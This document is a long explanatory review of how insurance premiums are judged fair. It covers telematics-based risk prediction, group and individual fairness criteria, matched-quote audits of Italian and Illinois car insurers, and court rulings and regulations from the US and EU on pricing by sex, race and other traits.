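An insurer can't learn much from one driver's claims, because accidents are rare. In the car insurance data used in *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026), about 95 per cent of policy periods had no claim. A driver with a 6 per cent chance of an accident each year has a 54 per cent chance of going ten years without one, and a driver with twice that risk has a 28 per cent chance. Telematics provides far more information about each driver, but the insurer needs other people's claims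 to work out how much hard braking or a long commute should add to a premium.

The size of the improvement depends on what the device measures. *Nightly Automobile Claims Prediction from Telematics-Derived Features* (2022) evaluated models by their AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen driver who made a claim than to one who didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A model that used only the number of journeys, the distance and the number of days on record scored 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.12 across ten tests. Models that used only features of driving behaviour scored no higher than 0.6.

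For comparison, prices based on all three features in district B would have an AUROC of about 0.65. So a model with an AUROC of 0.70 is useful for pricing a large number of customers, but it ranks many drivers in the wrong order. The result also suggests that much of the useful information in telematics data is how far people drive, which an insurer can partly learn from an odometer.

Behavioural data can still improve on the traditional features. In *Cost-sensitive Multi-class AdaBoost*, a model with 49 traditional and telematics features outperformed one that used only the 10 traditional ones. The five best telematics features were also more useful than the best traditional one, the number of years without a claim.

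Researchers at Toronto Metropolitan University compared models that used traditional features, telematics or both. Telematics improved predictions of how often people claim but added less to predictions of how much their claims cost. A pure premium depends on both, so better predictions of frequency improve only one part of the estimate. The combined model did not drastically change prices for most drivers. *A Portfolio-Anchored Frequency-Severity Risk Index for Trip and Driver Assessment* (2026) notes that most telematics methods still concentrate on frequency.

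The industry makes stronger claims. Finance Derivative's *From Theory to ROI* describes a study in which 30 days of driving data strongly predicted how often people would claim over the rest of the policy. In the study's model, cancelling the worst drivers' policies after 30 days cut the loss ratio, the share of premiums that goes on claims, by 6 per cent. This is evidence that the data can identify a costly group, but it doesn't show that the insurer knows the right price for each driver in that group. Those drivers would also lose their cover instead of getting a more accurate price.

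The estimate for one person can also be very uncertain. For the driver with 0.22 predicted claims a year, *From Explaining to Enabling* gives an upper bound of 0.39 at 80 per cent confidence. If each claim cost £10,000, expected claims would be £2,200 a year at the predicted rate and £3,900 at the upper bound.

That driver comes from a synthetic dataset of 100,000 policies, modelled on a Canadian insurer's records from 2013 to 2016. *Prescriptive Optimization for Adaptive Auto-insurance Pricing with Telematics Data* (2026) uses the same dataset and explains that the dataset's creators generated the driving features from real records and the claims with neural networks. Researchers can use it to compare methods without exposing anyone's data, but because the policyholders aren't real people, it can't show whether a price was right for a particular person.

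### From individual risk to sufficiency

Baumann and Loi conclude that insurers need a fairness test that doesn't require measuring individual risk. Actuarial fairness requires each customer's premium to equal that customer's expected claims. An auditor knows the premium but not the expected claims. The auditor could instead compare men and women who match on every feature in the insurer's model, but customers with the same features always get the same premium, so every model would pass.

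Baumann and Loi consider three group fairness criteria for private insurance, where they assume customers share only the cost of bad luck. The first is statistical parity, which requires the average premium to be the same for each group. Suppose group A has two low-risk members and one high-risk member, while group B has one low-risk member and two high-risk members. If people with the same risk must pay the same, the averages can be equal only if low-risk and high-risk people also pay the same. They reject this criterion because private insurers could not sustain a single price without compulsion.

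The second criterion requires equal average premiums for people in different groups who turn out to have the same claims. Baumann and Loi object that the purpose of insurance is to stop people's costs from depending on whether they have an accident. Prices can also violate the criterion even when each one equals expected claims. If premiums in district B were based on all three features, young drivers who had no accident would have paid about £890 on average, compared with about £490 for older ones.

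That leaves sufficiency, which Baumann and Loi write as

E(Y | D = d, A = 0) = E(Y | D = d, A = 1)

where A is the customer's group. People who pay the same premium d must have the same average claims in both groups. Suppose men and women each pay $800 a year, but the men's expected claims are twice the women's. Baumann and Loi compare this to a baker who sells men twice as much bread for the same money. What customers buy is the expectation that the insurer will cover their losses, and the women get half as much of it for their $800.

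Unlike actuarial fairness, sufficiency can be checked against actual claims. In district B, prices based on mileage fail to meet it across age groups, because young drivers who pay £400 claim £600 on average, while older drivers who pay £400 claim £200. With 1,000 drivers in each group, an auditor would expect 60 accidents among the young drivers and 20 among the older ones, which is strong evidence of a difference. With 50 in each, the auditor would expect three and one, which could easily be chance. Baumann and Loi warn that failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none.

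If an insurer fails the test, its prices are not actuarially fair, but passing doesn't prove that they are, because overcharges and undercharges can cancel out within each group. Sufficiency also doesn't require premiums to match claims, so an insurer could add £500 to every price and still pass. A stricter version, calibration within groups, requires that people in each group who pay a premium of d have average claims of d. This would detect the £500 markup but could still miss errors that cancel out.

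Baumann and Loi reply to the individual customer that insurers can determine risk only for groups large enough to provide reliable averages. This explains why an auditor has to test groups, but it doesn't show that a customer has no complaint when the group's average is right. By their own account, each customer has an expected value, and the premium could differ from it.

In the commentary *Algorithmic Fairness, Risk, and the Dominant Protective Agency* (2023), Franke connects Baumann and Loi's argument to the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of how a minimal state could arise. Nozick imagined people paying private agencies to protect their rights, until one agency dominated a territory and became a kind of state. Such an agency resembles an insurer, since clients pay in advance for protection they may never need. Franke argues that the choice of a fairness criterion for insurers therefore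 matters for political philosophy too. However, in their case for sufficiency, Baumann and Loi assume a private market in which customers have no duty to help one another with higher risks. People may reasonably expect more solidarity from a state.

Sufficiency also leaves the insurer free to choose between very different prices. Suppose half the drivers in each row of the district B table are women, and they have the same accident rate as the men in that row. All four ways of setting prices then satisfy both sufficiency and its stricter version between men and women. A young woman with low mileage could pay £400, £600, £700 or £900, and an auditor who compared only men and women would find nothing wrong with any of these prices.

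## What do individual-fairness tests show about insurance prices?

Comparing the average premiums of men and women can miss large differences between particular customers. Researchers look for those differences by requesting quotes for two invented drivers who match in everything but one trait. This tests for fairness through unawareness, which requires insurers to ignore the trait when setting prices. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026) describes the European Union's ban on pricing by sex in the same way, as a requirement that a man and a woman with the same risk profile pay the same premium.

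### Quotes for matched drivers

Car insurance is compulsory in Italy, and insurance websites ask for a driver's sex and birthplace before they show quotes. For *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance* (2021), Fabris, Mishler and colleagues entered 2,160 driver profiles into a popular comparison website in July 2020 and collected 19,608 quotes from nine companies. The profiles combined two sexes and six birthplaces with different ages, cities, cars, mileages and claims records. The researchers also repeated some queries exactly, to measure how much quotes vary for reasons other than the driver's details.

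Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2025), in *Testing software for non-discrimination*, repeated the audit in January 2024 with 7,680 queries. The table compares the average of the five cheapest quotes for each profile. A positive difference means the first driver in the pair was quoted more.

| Year | Matched pair | Median difference | Range of the middle 90% | Pairs within €5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
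| 2020 | Born in Naples / Milan | €53 | −€50 to €331 | 6% |
| 2020 | Born in Ghana / Milan | €84 | −€48 to €521 | 5% |
| 2020 | Born in Laos / Milan | €78 | −€60 to €437 | 6% |
| 2020 | Woman / man | €0 | −€173 to €187 | 39% |
| 2020 | Identical queries | €0 | −€6 to €11 | 89% |
| 2024 | Born in Naples / Milan | €113 | −€199 to €382 | 4% |
| 2024 | Born in Morocco / Milan | €252 | −€178 to €1,187 | 0% |
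| 2024 | Born in China / Milan | €128 | −€75 to €712 | 4% |
| 2024 | Woman / man | €0 | −€61 to €128 | 78% |
| 2024 | Identical queries | €0 | €0 to €0 | 98% |

The two audits used different countries and ages, so the larger gaps in 2024 don't prove that insurers had become less fair.

In 2020 neither sex was at a systematic disadvantage, but the man and woman in most matched pairs were quoted different prices. In about one pair in twenty, the woman's quotes were at least €187 higher than the man's, and in another one in twenty they were at least €173 lower. A comparison of group averages doesn't show these differences because they cancel out.

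Prices differed partly because different companies appeared in the results. In the pairs where the man's cheapest quote was furthest below the woman's, the company that made his offer was missing from her results 84 per cent of the time. Some of this may be chance, because 17 per cent of identical queries also differed by one quote. When Fabris and colleagues got quotes directly from one company's website, the prices for 80 per cent of the pairs that differed only in sex were within €5 of each other. Drivers born in Ghana or Laos were still quoted a median of €213 more than drivers born in Milan. The evidence that birthplace affects prices is therefore stronger than the evidence that sex does.

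The surcharge for drivers born in Laos is also relevant to the generalisation objection. Only 69 Laotian citizens lived in Italy, so Fabris and colleagues think that insurers probably chose the surcharge without statistical evidence. Insurers judged these drivers as members of a group they knew almost nothing about. A matched-pair test needs only two quotes, but a sufficiency test could hardly have detected the problem, because so few drivers cannot provide a reliable average.

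But the comparison objection still applies to matched pairs, since an insurer could close a €78 gap by charging the driver from Milan €78 more. Customers also struggle to make the comparison themselves. In AlgorithmWatch's *Costly birthplace*, a customer, Enwerenezor, explains that insurers' systems already hold personal information linked to an Italian tax code, so buyers no longer see how the price would change with a different birthplace.

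The auditor must also decide which traits should make no difference. Rondina and colleagues found that living in Naples instead of Milan added a median of €278 to the quote. They point out that Milan had more road accidents and a higher rate of road deaths per resident. That casts some doubt on the surcharge, but claims per insured car could still be higher in Naples. The auditor cannot tell from the quotes alone whether two drivers from different cities are similar in the way that matters.

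### When a permitted feature stands in for race

A matched pair will show no difference in price if an insurer ignores a forbidden trait but uses a permitted feature closely related to it. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) studies this problem with 2017 quotes from 34 insurers in Illinois. ProPublica had collected the quotes for one invented driver in 923 zip codes. She is a 30-year-old schoolteacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry. Her profile doesn't include her race, so an audit that changed only her race would find no difference in price.

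Huang and Hooker instead compared zip codes where at least half the residents are non-white with all other zip codes. They allowed for average claims in each area and for whether it was in Chicago. The schoolteacher still paid between $34 and $158 a year more in the mostly non-white areas, depending on the insurer. To pass, an insurer had to show that its gap was smaller than $18.51, or 5 per cent of the average premium, and all 34 failed.

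They also tested whether the insurers' use of area risk partly stood in for race. They estimated the effect of area risk on prices with and without accounting for the area's racial make-up. If the effect changes when race is included, area risk is partly acting as a proxy for race.

Both estimates come from the same fixed prices, but the usual formula treats them as independent and so greatly overstates the uncertainty about the difference between them. Correcting this reduced the standard error by 92 per cent on average. The number of insurers with a statistically significant proxy effect rose from none to all 34, and for 16 of them the effect also exceeded the researchers' 10 per cent threshold.

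Here, a group test can find a pattern that a matched pair would miss. The pattern doesn't prove that any particular insurer discriminated, and Huang and Hooker don't claim that it does. Their measure of risk was an average across insurers from 2012 to 2014, so it may leave out legitimate reasons for the price differences.

### The discrimination-free price

An insurer that drops a protected trait can still charge for it indirectly, as in the red-car example. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Wüthrich and co-authors, 2022) calls this proxy discrimination. Suppose two groups of drivers have the same permitted features, but expected claims are £400 in one group and £600 in the other. Postcode makes no difference to claims within either group. The £600 group makes up 80 per cent of drivers in postcode P and 20 per cent in postcode Q.

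| | Postcode P | Postcode Q |
|---|---|---|
| Price if the model drops the trait | £560 | £440 |
| Discrimination-free price | £500 | £500 |

When the model drops the trait, it charges everyone in a postcode the average for that postcode. In P this is 0.2 × £400 + 0.8 × £600 = £560. A driver from the cheaper group therefore pays £120 more in P than in Q, only because most of the neighbours in P belong to the other group.

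The actuary Mathias Lindholm and colleagues proposed a way to prevent this. The insurer first fits a model that includes the trait, then averages its predictions for the two groups with the same weights for every customer:

price(x) = μ(x, a) × P(a) + μ(x, b) × P(b)

Here μ(x, a) is the amount that someone in group a with permitted features x is expected to claim, and P(a) is that group's share of all customers. If each group makes up half of all customers, the price in both postcodes is 0.5 × £400 + 0.5 × £600 = £500.

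This stops the neighbours' group from affecting a customer's price, a real unfairness that remains if the insurer only drops the trait. But nobody pays the claims expected for their own group, let alone for themselves. The price also depends on how the groups are weighted. If the cheaper group made up 70 per cent of customers, everyone would pay £460. The method therefore supports the generalisation objection, since it builds each "fair" price from the average costs of two groups.

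The £500 price also violates sufficiency, because people who pay the same premium have average claims of £400 in one group and £600 in the other. More generally, Fahrenwaldt, Furrer and colleagues (2024) note in *Fairness* that satisfying this standard doesn't guarantee group fairness, and that adjusting for one may undermine the other.

They also report that researchers at a 2023 workshop could not agree on how far the method depends on assumptions about causes. This might matter in the example if the more expensive group has higher claims only because its members drive more. The extra cost in postcode P would then reflect higher mileage, which an insurer could legitimately charge for if it recorded mileage, and the £500 price would remove a difference that many people consider fair.

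### Scoring models on four tests

In *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*, Boonen, Fan and Quan score pricing models on accuracy and on group, individual and counterfactual fairness, with sex as the protected trait. They use two sets of motor insurance records, with 100,000 and 17,001 policies.

The individual score is a local version of the Lipschitz constant. For each customer, the calculation finds the most similar other customer on the permitted features and divides the difference in their premiums by the distance between them. The score is the 95th percentile of these ratios. The counterfactual score estimates how much being a woman instead of a man changes the premium.

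The table gives results for the larger dataset with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The best value is 1 for the premium ratio and 0 for the counterfactual score. Lower values are better in the other two columns.

| Pricing model | Prediction error | Women's average premium ÷ men's | Individual score | Counterfactual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses sex | 459.10 | 0.743 | 1,398 | −19.96 |
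| Drops sex | 462.37 | 0.892 | 1,400 | 1.14 |
| Removes the part of each feature that sex predicts | 465.78 | 0.946 | 1,391 | −6.17 |
| Discrimination-free price | 461.30 | 0.885 | 1,363 | 1.25 |
| Aligns the two groups' price distributions | 461.32 | 0.889 | 1,368 | 4.82 |
| Learns from claims adjusted for sex | 462.90 | 0.886 | 1,316 | 0.10 |
| Combines the third and sixth models | 462.71 | 0.936 | 1,272 | −1.04 |

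No model is best on every score. Dropping sex closes more than half of the gap in average premiums and almost eliminates the counterfactual effect, but the individual score doesn't improve. A model can therefore ignore sex completely and still charge near neighbours very different prices. (The fifth result is puzzling, because that method is supposed to give women and men the same distribution of premiums, yet women's average is still 11 per cent lower.)

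Distances run from 0 to 1, so a score of 1,400 means two neighbours 0.01 apart can have premiums that differ by 14 in the currency of the data. The combined model reduces this to about 13. Boonen and colleagues chose that model by giving accuracy, group fairness and individual fairness a weight of 0.3 each, and counterfactual fairness a weight of 0.1. Different weights could have led to a different choice.

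The individual score detects a problem that averages can miss. XGBoost sorts customers into boxes, and the price can jump at the edge of a box, so a tiny difference between two drivers can cost one of them a lot. The older statistical models that Boonen and colleagues tested change prices more smoothly and generally got better individual scores, although they predicted claims less accurately. But a smooth price isn't necessarily correct. An insurer that charged everyone £5,000 would get a perfect score of 0, as expected from the comparison objection.

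Boonen and colleagues also suggest that an insurer's estimate of expected losses could serve as the similarity metric. An insurer that charged its own estimates would then always satisfy the Lipschitz condition, even if those estimates were badly wrong.

### Individual measures that use averages

Boonen and colleagues base the counterfactual score in *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* on what they call an "individual treatment effect", but they calculate this effect for small groups of customers rather than for each person. A causal forest algorithm sorts customers with similar features into these groups, called leaves. In each leaf, the researchers subtract the men's average premium from the women's. The score is the median of these differences.

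Suppose one leaf contains two women who pay £300 and £700 and two men who each pay £500. Both sexes pay £500 on average, so the effect is 0, even though one woman pays £200 less than each man and the other pays £200 more. Boonen and colleagues also plot the full spread of effects, which shows differences between leaves but not within them. This limitation supports the generalisation objection to their measure, but not to every individual test, because a matched pair of quotes would reveal the £200 gaps.

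Moriah, Vermet and Charpentier (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Biases in Motor Insurance Pricing*, come closer to a result for each person. They compare each customer's premium with the average premium of that customer's nearest neighbours of the opposite sex. A woman who pays £100 more than similar men has a gap of £100. But their overall score averages the gaps within each sex, so the gap of another woman who pays £100 less than similar men would cancel hers out.

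They also tried to correct each premium by subtracting its gap, but this didn't make prices fairer. Suppose a woman pays £600, a man pays £400, and each is the other's only neighbour. Her gap is £200 and his is −£200, so correcting both at once would just swap their prices. With more customers, moving one person's price towards the neighbours' average can move it away from the prices of other people who count that person as a neighbour. Moriah and colleagues therefore make small corrections, alternate between the sexes and recalculate the gaps each time.

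This difficulty gives the comparison objection some practical force. The method has no independent figure for what the woman should pay, so her target price changes whenever her neighbours' prices do.

### Limiting the ratio between two prices

A regulator might want to allow small price differences between groups but not large ones. In their paper on α-fair pricing, Zhang and colleagues require that, among people with identical permitted features, the lowest premium be at least α times the highest. If α is 1, they must all pay the same. If α is 0.8 and the highest premium is £500, nobody can pay less than £400.

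The rule follows from an extreme similarity metric, in which the distance between two people is 0 if their permitted features are identical and infinite otherwise. It therefore places no limit on the price difference between people whose permitted features differ even slightly. An insurer could charge someone who drives 10,001 miles a year ten times as much as someone who drives 10,000.

Zhang and colleagues add a solvency requirement, under which the premiums of people with the same permitted features must cover their expected claims. Among the prices that meet both requirements, their method chooses those with the smallest squared error. With α at 0.8, the method would give these prices in the two postcodes from the earlier example.

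| | Postcode P | Postcode Q |
|---|---|---|
| Driver from the cheaper group | £469 | £422 |
| Driver from the dearer group | £586 | £528 |

Each postcode satisfies the cap exactly, but drivers from the same group with the same expected claims pay about 11 per cent more in P than in Q. The α-fairness test cannot detect this because it never compares people in different postcodes.

The method can also make low-risk customers pay more than they would if everyone paid the same price. In an example from the paper, 90 per cent of customers have expected claims of 10, the rest have expected claims of 100, and α is 0.5. A single price of 19 would cover all claims. Under the method, low-risk customers pay 22.31 and high-risk customers pay 44.62, an average of 24.54.

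Both groups could pay less without breaking the rules. Prices of about 17.27 and 34.55 have the same ratio and would still cover the expected claims, but the method rejects them because their squared error is larger. The cap on the ratio doesn't prevent the overcharge, for the same reason that the Lipschitz condition allowed an insurer to charge both Maya and Tom £900.

The method does avoid one weakness of the Lipschitz condition. Zhang and colleagues prove that, among people with the same permitted features, the method never charges a group with lower expected claims more than a group with higher ones.

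The cap reduces accuracy more on some data than on others. In one simulation, raising α from 0.2 to 0.8 increased the squared error from 1,660 to 7,039. On American health insurance data, with sex as the protected trait, the error was 10.41 for every value of α up to 0.6 and rose only to 10.70 at 0.8.

Zhang and colleagues also report that the discrimination-free price failed to cover expected claims in their tests, with a margin of −9.87 in that simulation. This isn't good evidence against the method, because the shortfall must have come from errors in estimating the price. Sex was unrelated to the permitted features in the simulated data, so the discrimination-free price should have matched average claims exactly. A real shortfall can arise when the groups are unevenly spread, as in postcode P, where a price of £500 doesn't cover average claims of £560.

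### From estimated claims to the final price

The experiments with adjusted premiums mostly concern estimated claims, which are only one part of a price. Insurers may also consider what competitors charge and how likely a customer is to leave. Fahrenwaldt and colleagues warn that discrimination can enter at any of these stages of pricing. In UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework*, Huang reports that a fair claims model doesn't guarantee fair final premiums.

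Huang adds that equal premiums can widen gaps in markup, the difference between what customers pay and what they are expected to cost. At the discrimination-free price of £500, the insurer expects to make £100 on a driver from the group that costs less to insure and lose £100 on one from the group that costs more. To charge both drivers the same markup, the insurer would have to charge them different premiums.

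Audits of quotes test the prices that insurers actually offer. But they can't show how much of the €252 surcharge for a driver born in Morocco comes from the insurers' estimates of claims and how much from their markups.

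## What do the law and the public count as a fair risk price?

Depending on the law, a court can judge whether a price difference is unlawful by comparing two people, the averages of two groups, or a price and the claims it is meant to cover. The same premium can pass one of these tests and fail another.

### A true generalisation about women

Women live longer than men on average, so a pension that pays both the same monthly amount costs more to provide to the average woman. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power therefore required women to contribute 14.84 per cent more than comparable men. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled that this violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids employers to discriminate against "any individual" because of sex or race.

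The court accepted the statistics but objected that "[e]ven a true generalization about the class" doesn't justify disadvantaging someone whom it doesn't fit. Many of the women would die sooner than the average man, after paying more throughout their careers and getting nothing extra. The court asked whether the Department would have treated a person differently if that person had been of the other sex. Researchers make the same comparison when they request quotes for a man and a woman who match in everything else.

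The Department replied that nobody could know in advance which women would die early, and that without the extra charge men would subsidise women. The court agreed about the subsidy, but pointed out that such subsidies are common in group insurance. For example, healthy workers help pay for the medical care of less healthy ones, and unmarried workers help pay for the pensions of married ones. Congress had decided that employers could not treat workers differently by sex to avoid such a subsidy.

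Two justices defended the Department's reasoning. Justice Blackmun thought it unrealistic to demand individual analysis in insurance, because an employer can test a job applicant's skills but can't find out when an employee will die. Chief Justice Burger argued that when a pension can't be tailored to each person, nothing should prevent an employer from relying on sound statistics.

They had a point, because the ruling didn't make anyone's contribution individual. If each man had paid $100 a month and each woman $114.84, a single rate that raised the same total would be about $102.47. A woman who died at 66 and one who lived to 95 would both pay it, just as both had paid $114.84 before. The court replaced an average for women with an average for all employees. It protected individuals from one kind of generalisation, a narrower aim than charging each person for their own risk.

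### Equal payments or equal value?

Arizona's pension plan took equal contributions from men and women but paid women less each month. Employees could buy an annuity, a monthly income for life, only from companies the state had chosen. All of these companies used mortality tables that accounted for sex but not for smoking, weight or medical history. Nathalie Norris, a state employee who put $199.50 a month into the plan, sued. According to Education Week (1983), the plan offered women $34 a month less than men, and her lawyer told the court, "We must treat individuals as individuals, not as group statistics."

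In *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983), Arizona argued that its lower monthly pensions for women were worth as much in total as men's. For example, if a retired man can expect to live 15 more years and a retired woman 18, then $400 a month for him and about $333 for her both come to $72,000, ignoring interest. The court rejected this defence because the two pensions have the same value only if the state may use sex to predict how long each person will live, which *Manhart* had forbidden. The court added that the same argument would let employers pay lower pensions to workers of one race.

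Arizona and the court both wanted equal treatment, but Arizona compared expected lifetime payments and the court compared monthly payments. The Lipschitz condition has the same ambiguity, since someone has to choose how to measure treatment as well as similarity.

The American Council of Life Insurance and the National Association of Insurance Commissioners supported Arizona, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the National Insurance Consumer Organization supported Norris. *Reverse Sex Discrimination*, a reply to *Manhart* posted online by Cambridge University Press in 2018, defends a position close to Arizona's. It holds that equal pay requires equal employer contributions, which produce benefits of equal actuarial value. This would treat women and men equally as groups, but a woman who died at the same age as a male colleague would have received less than he did.

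The rulings apply to employers, not insurers. In *Manhart* the court said an employer could set aside equal sums and let retirees buy the largest annuity they could find on the open market. Burger found this odd, because a woman who did so would face the same mortality tables. The open market also leaves room for adverse selection. A male employee in Arizona could refuse the equal annuity, take his savings as a lump sum, and look for a better annuity elsewhere, although he would owe tax on the whole sum at once. If many men did this, mostly women would be left in the equal plan, and the company would have to reduce everyone's payments.

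### Men and women in comparable situations

The European Union's ban applies to insurers themselves. A 2004 directive required equal premiums and benefits for men and women but let member states make exceptions where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in risk. The Belgian consumer association Test-Achats and two individuals challenged a Belgian law that used this option. In *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice declared the option invalid from 21 December 2012. Until then, every member state had let life insurers price by sex, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011).

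The court applied the principle that a law needs an objective justification if it treats comparable situations differently or different situations alike. The second half goes beyond the Lipschitz condition, which never requires different treatment. Without asking whether men and women have the same risk, the court reasoned that the directive already treated their situations as comparable, so an exception with no time limit contradicted the directive's purpose.

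In the terms of individual fairness, lawmakers chose a similarity metric that ignores sex but not age. Under the Commission's guidelines, two people of different ages are not in comparable situations when they buy life insurance, so a price difference based on a sound risk assessment is not discrimination. Age and sex both help to predict when people die, so the reason for treating them differently must be a moral or political judgement, as Fleisher found for similarity metrics in general.

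The guidelines also set limits on the ban. Insurers may still use sex to calculate how much money to keep in reserve, as long as it doesn't affect an individual's price. They may charge more for cars with large engines, even if men drive more of them, because engine size is a risk factor in its own right, but they may not price car insurance by the driver's size or weight. A health insurer may consider a customer's sex when it assesses a family history of breast cancer, because that history implies a different risk for a man than for a woman.

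The ruling did not cover workplace pensions. The Commission said that a separate directive still allowed them to pay men and women different benefits if actuarial data justified it. The American position is almost the reverse, since the Supreme Court restricted employers and left insurers free.

The engine example concerns indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage. As van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2024) explain in *AI, insurance, discrimination and unfair differentiation*, an insurer can defend such a rule by showing that its aim is legitimate and its means are appropriate and necessary. A court therefore looks first at the effect on a group and then at the insurer's reasons, which can include the accuracy of the price. An insurer that prices directly by sex or ethnicity has no such defence.

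Insurers reasonably worry about equal pricing. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* warns that tables ignoring sex can hide real differences in risk and encourage adverse selection, especially when an insurer has many more customers of one sex than the other.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for insurers but no new test of whether their prices are fair. It classifies AI systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance as high-risk. Before using such a system, insurers must assess its effect on fundamental rights, including which groups it is likely to affect. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. Car insurance is not on the high-risk list. In an August 2025 opinion on insurers' other AI systems, the European insurance authority, EIOPA,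 asked insurers to make reasonable efforts to remove bias from their data and to monitor results.

### Equal rates for equal risks

American states have long had insurance laws against "unfair discrimination", a phrase that has a different meaning in civil rights law. New Mexico's *Unfair discrimination prohibited; life and health insurance* (1984) forbids life insurers to discriminate unfairly between people "of the same class and equal expectation of life". It forbids health insurers to do so between people of the same class and "essentially the same hazard". Kentucky's *Unfair discrimination prohibited* has a similar rule in other kinds of insurance for customers with "substantially like" risks, but exempts premiums in effect under another part of the state's insurance code.

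These laws resemble the Lipschitz condition when the distance between two people is close to 0. If Maya and Tom are in the same class and both have expected claims of £400, an insurer can't charge her £400 and him £900. But the laws restrict prices less than the Lipschitz condition does when two people are only fairly similar. If Tom's expected claims were £500, the condition would limit the difference in their prices to £100, whereas a rule about equal risks might not apply to them.

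The word "class" also gives insurers much control over who is compared with whom. An insurer that puts men and women in separate classes can charge them different rates and still treat members of the same class alike. Los Angeles could have defended its pension contributions this way, since women with the same life expectancy in its tables all paid the same rate. The state rules therefore allow the generalisation that *Manhart* rejected, unless another law forbids the insurer to classify people by sex.

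The comparison objection applies too, because charging both Maya and Tom £900 would satisfy a rule about equal rates. Many states address this with a separate ban on excessive rates.

### Colorado's comparison between groups

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021) forbids unfair discrimination based on race, religion, sex, disability and several other traits. It is aimed particularly at models that use external data, such as credit scores, purchasing habits, education and court records. The law's definition of unfair discrimination includes using such data or models when three things are true:

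- They are correlated with a protected trait.
- Their use has a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that trait.
- That outcome goes beyond what the law calls a "reasonable correlation" with the insurance practice, which covers the insurer's losses and underwriting costs.

Suppose claims average $500 in one racial group and $600 in another, but a model based on credit scores charges them $550 and $750 on average. The difference in premiums is $200, twice the difference in claims. A $100 difference would probably be acceptable. The law might count the extra $100 as unfair, though it doesn't define how much is reasonable.

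This is close to Eva's version of the Lipschitz condition for groups, and neither detects a markup added to every premium or a swap of premiums within a group.

Consumer groups had asked the governor to sign the bill. In *Support for SB21-169* (2021), published by the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, they wrote that insurers' use of big data and algorithms could perpetuate systemic racism, "perhaps inadvertently". A group comparison suits that concern because it doesn't require proof that an insurer meant to discriminate. The law also makes concessions to insurers. The state's insurance commissioner must consult them and consider the effect of any rules on their solvency, and life insurers may keep using medical information directly related to mortality.

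In August 2025 the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended the state's rules for life insurers to car and health insurers. According to the Actuarial Review, these insurers had to comply fully by 1 July 2026, and the regulation explicitly counts telematics as external data. An insurer that sets prices by how someone brakes therefore has to check whether the results discriminate. Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025) explains that the required checks cover only race, although the law protects many other traits, and that insurers must correct any unfair discrimination that their quantitative testing reveals.

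The regulator has not decided what that testing should involve. A 2023 draft for life insurance, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, had separate sections on testing approvals, premiums and individual variables, and another on estimating customers' race and ethnicity. Insurers would need these estimates because the law doesn't require them to collect this information. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* reports that life, car and health insurers don't have to describe any quantitative testing in their annual reports until the regulator adopts standards. Insurers must therefore have a system for detecting racial discrimination, even though there is no official test for it.

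Individual customers get little evidence from this process, because the law makes the documents that insurers give the regulator confidential and bars their use in private lawsuits. Ben-David and colleagues consider a test individual if people can prove a violation with their own cases, but a Colorado driver who suspects a violation would need data on whole groups, which only the insurer and the regulator have.

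| Legal rule | Comparison | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| *Manhart* and *Norris* | An employee's treatment with what it would have been if their sex were different | Individuals, against generalisations about sex |
| EU rule on sex | A man's and a woman's premiums and benefits when nothing else distinguishes them | Individuals, against generalisations about sex |
| State rules on equal risks | Two customers with the same class and risk | Consistent prices within the insurer's classes |
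| Colorado's definition | The gap in groups' outcomes with what losses and costs can justify | Groups, with an allowance for accurate pricing |
| Community rating | Everyone on the same plan | Solidarity |

Community rating, in the last row, requires an insurer to charge everyone on a plan the same premium regardless of their health. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* gives Ireland's private health insurance as an example. A healthy customer there can't object that the premium exceeds their expected claims, because the system is designed to share the cost of claims among customers.

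### When a lawful price still seems unfair

A price can be lawful and accurate and still seem unfair to the customer. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius call this "other unfair differentiation", meaning that it doesn't harm a group that discrimination law protects. The EU directives that apply to insurance cover only sex and ethnicity, although many member states protect more traits.

They suggest four signs that a price may be unfair:

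- The customer can't influence the premium.
- The insurer uses a characteristic that seems irrelevant to the customer.
- The price reinforces financial inequality.
- The price or policy excludes some people from insurance.

Suppose a car insurer discovers that people who shop late at night make more claims, and charges them more. The customers could change their habits, so the first sign is absent, but many of them would not see how shopping relates to driving, so the second is present. If most late shoppers work night shifts for low pay, the third sign is present too. The price would still satisfy the Lipschitz condition if the metric were based on the insurer's own estimates of expected claims.

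The signs can also conflict. Pricing by mileage gives drivers some control and is obviously connected to accidents, but people who can't afford to live near their work pay more. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius offer the list as a starting point for judgement and don't claim that any of the signs always makes a price unfair. They say only that control over the premium "probably" affects what consumers think.

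### Whom people compare themselves with

Customers rarely know what the average man or woman pays, but they may know what their friends pay. Charpentier (2025), in *Perceived Fairness in Networks*, models how such comparisons could affect people's sense of fairness. If h(i) is person i's chance of a favourable decision, the person perceives the decision as fair when

average of h among i's contacts ≤ h(i)

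In other words, people feel fairly treated if they do at least as well as the average of the people they know.

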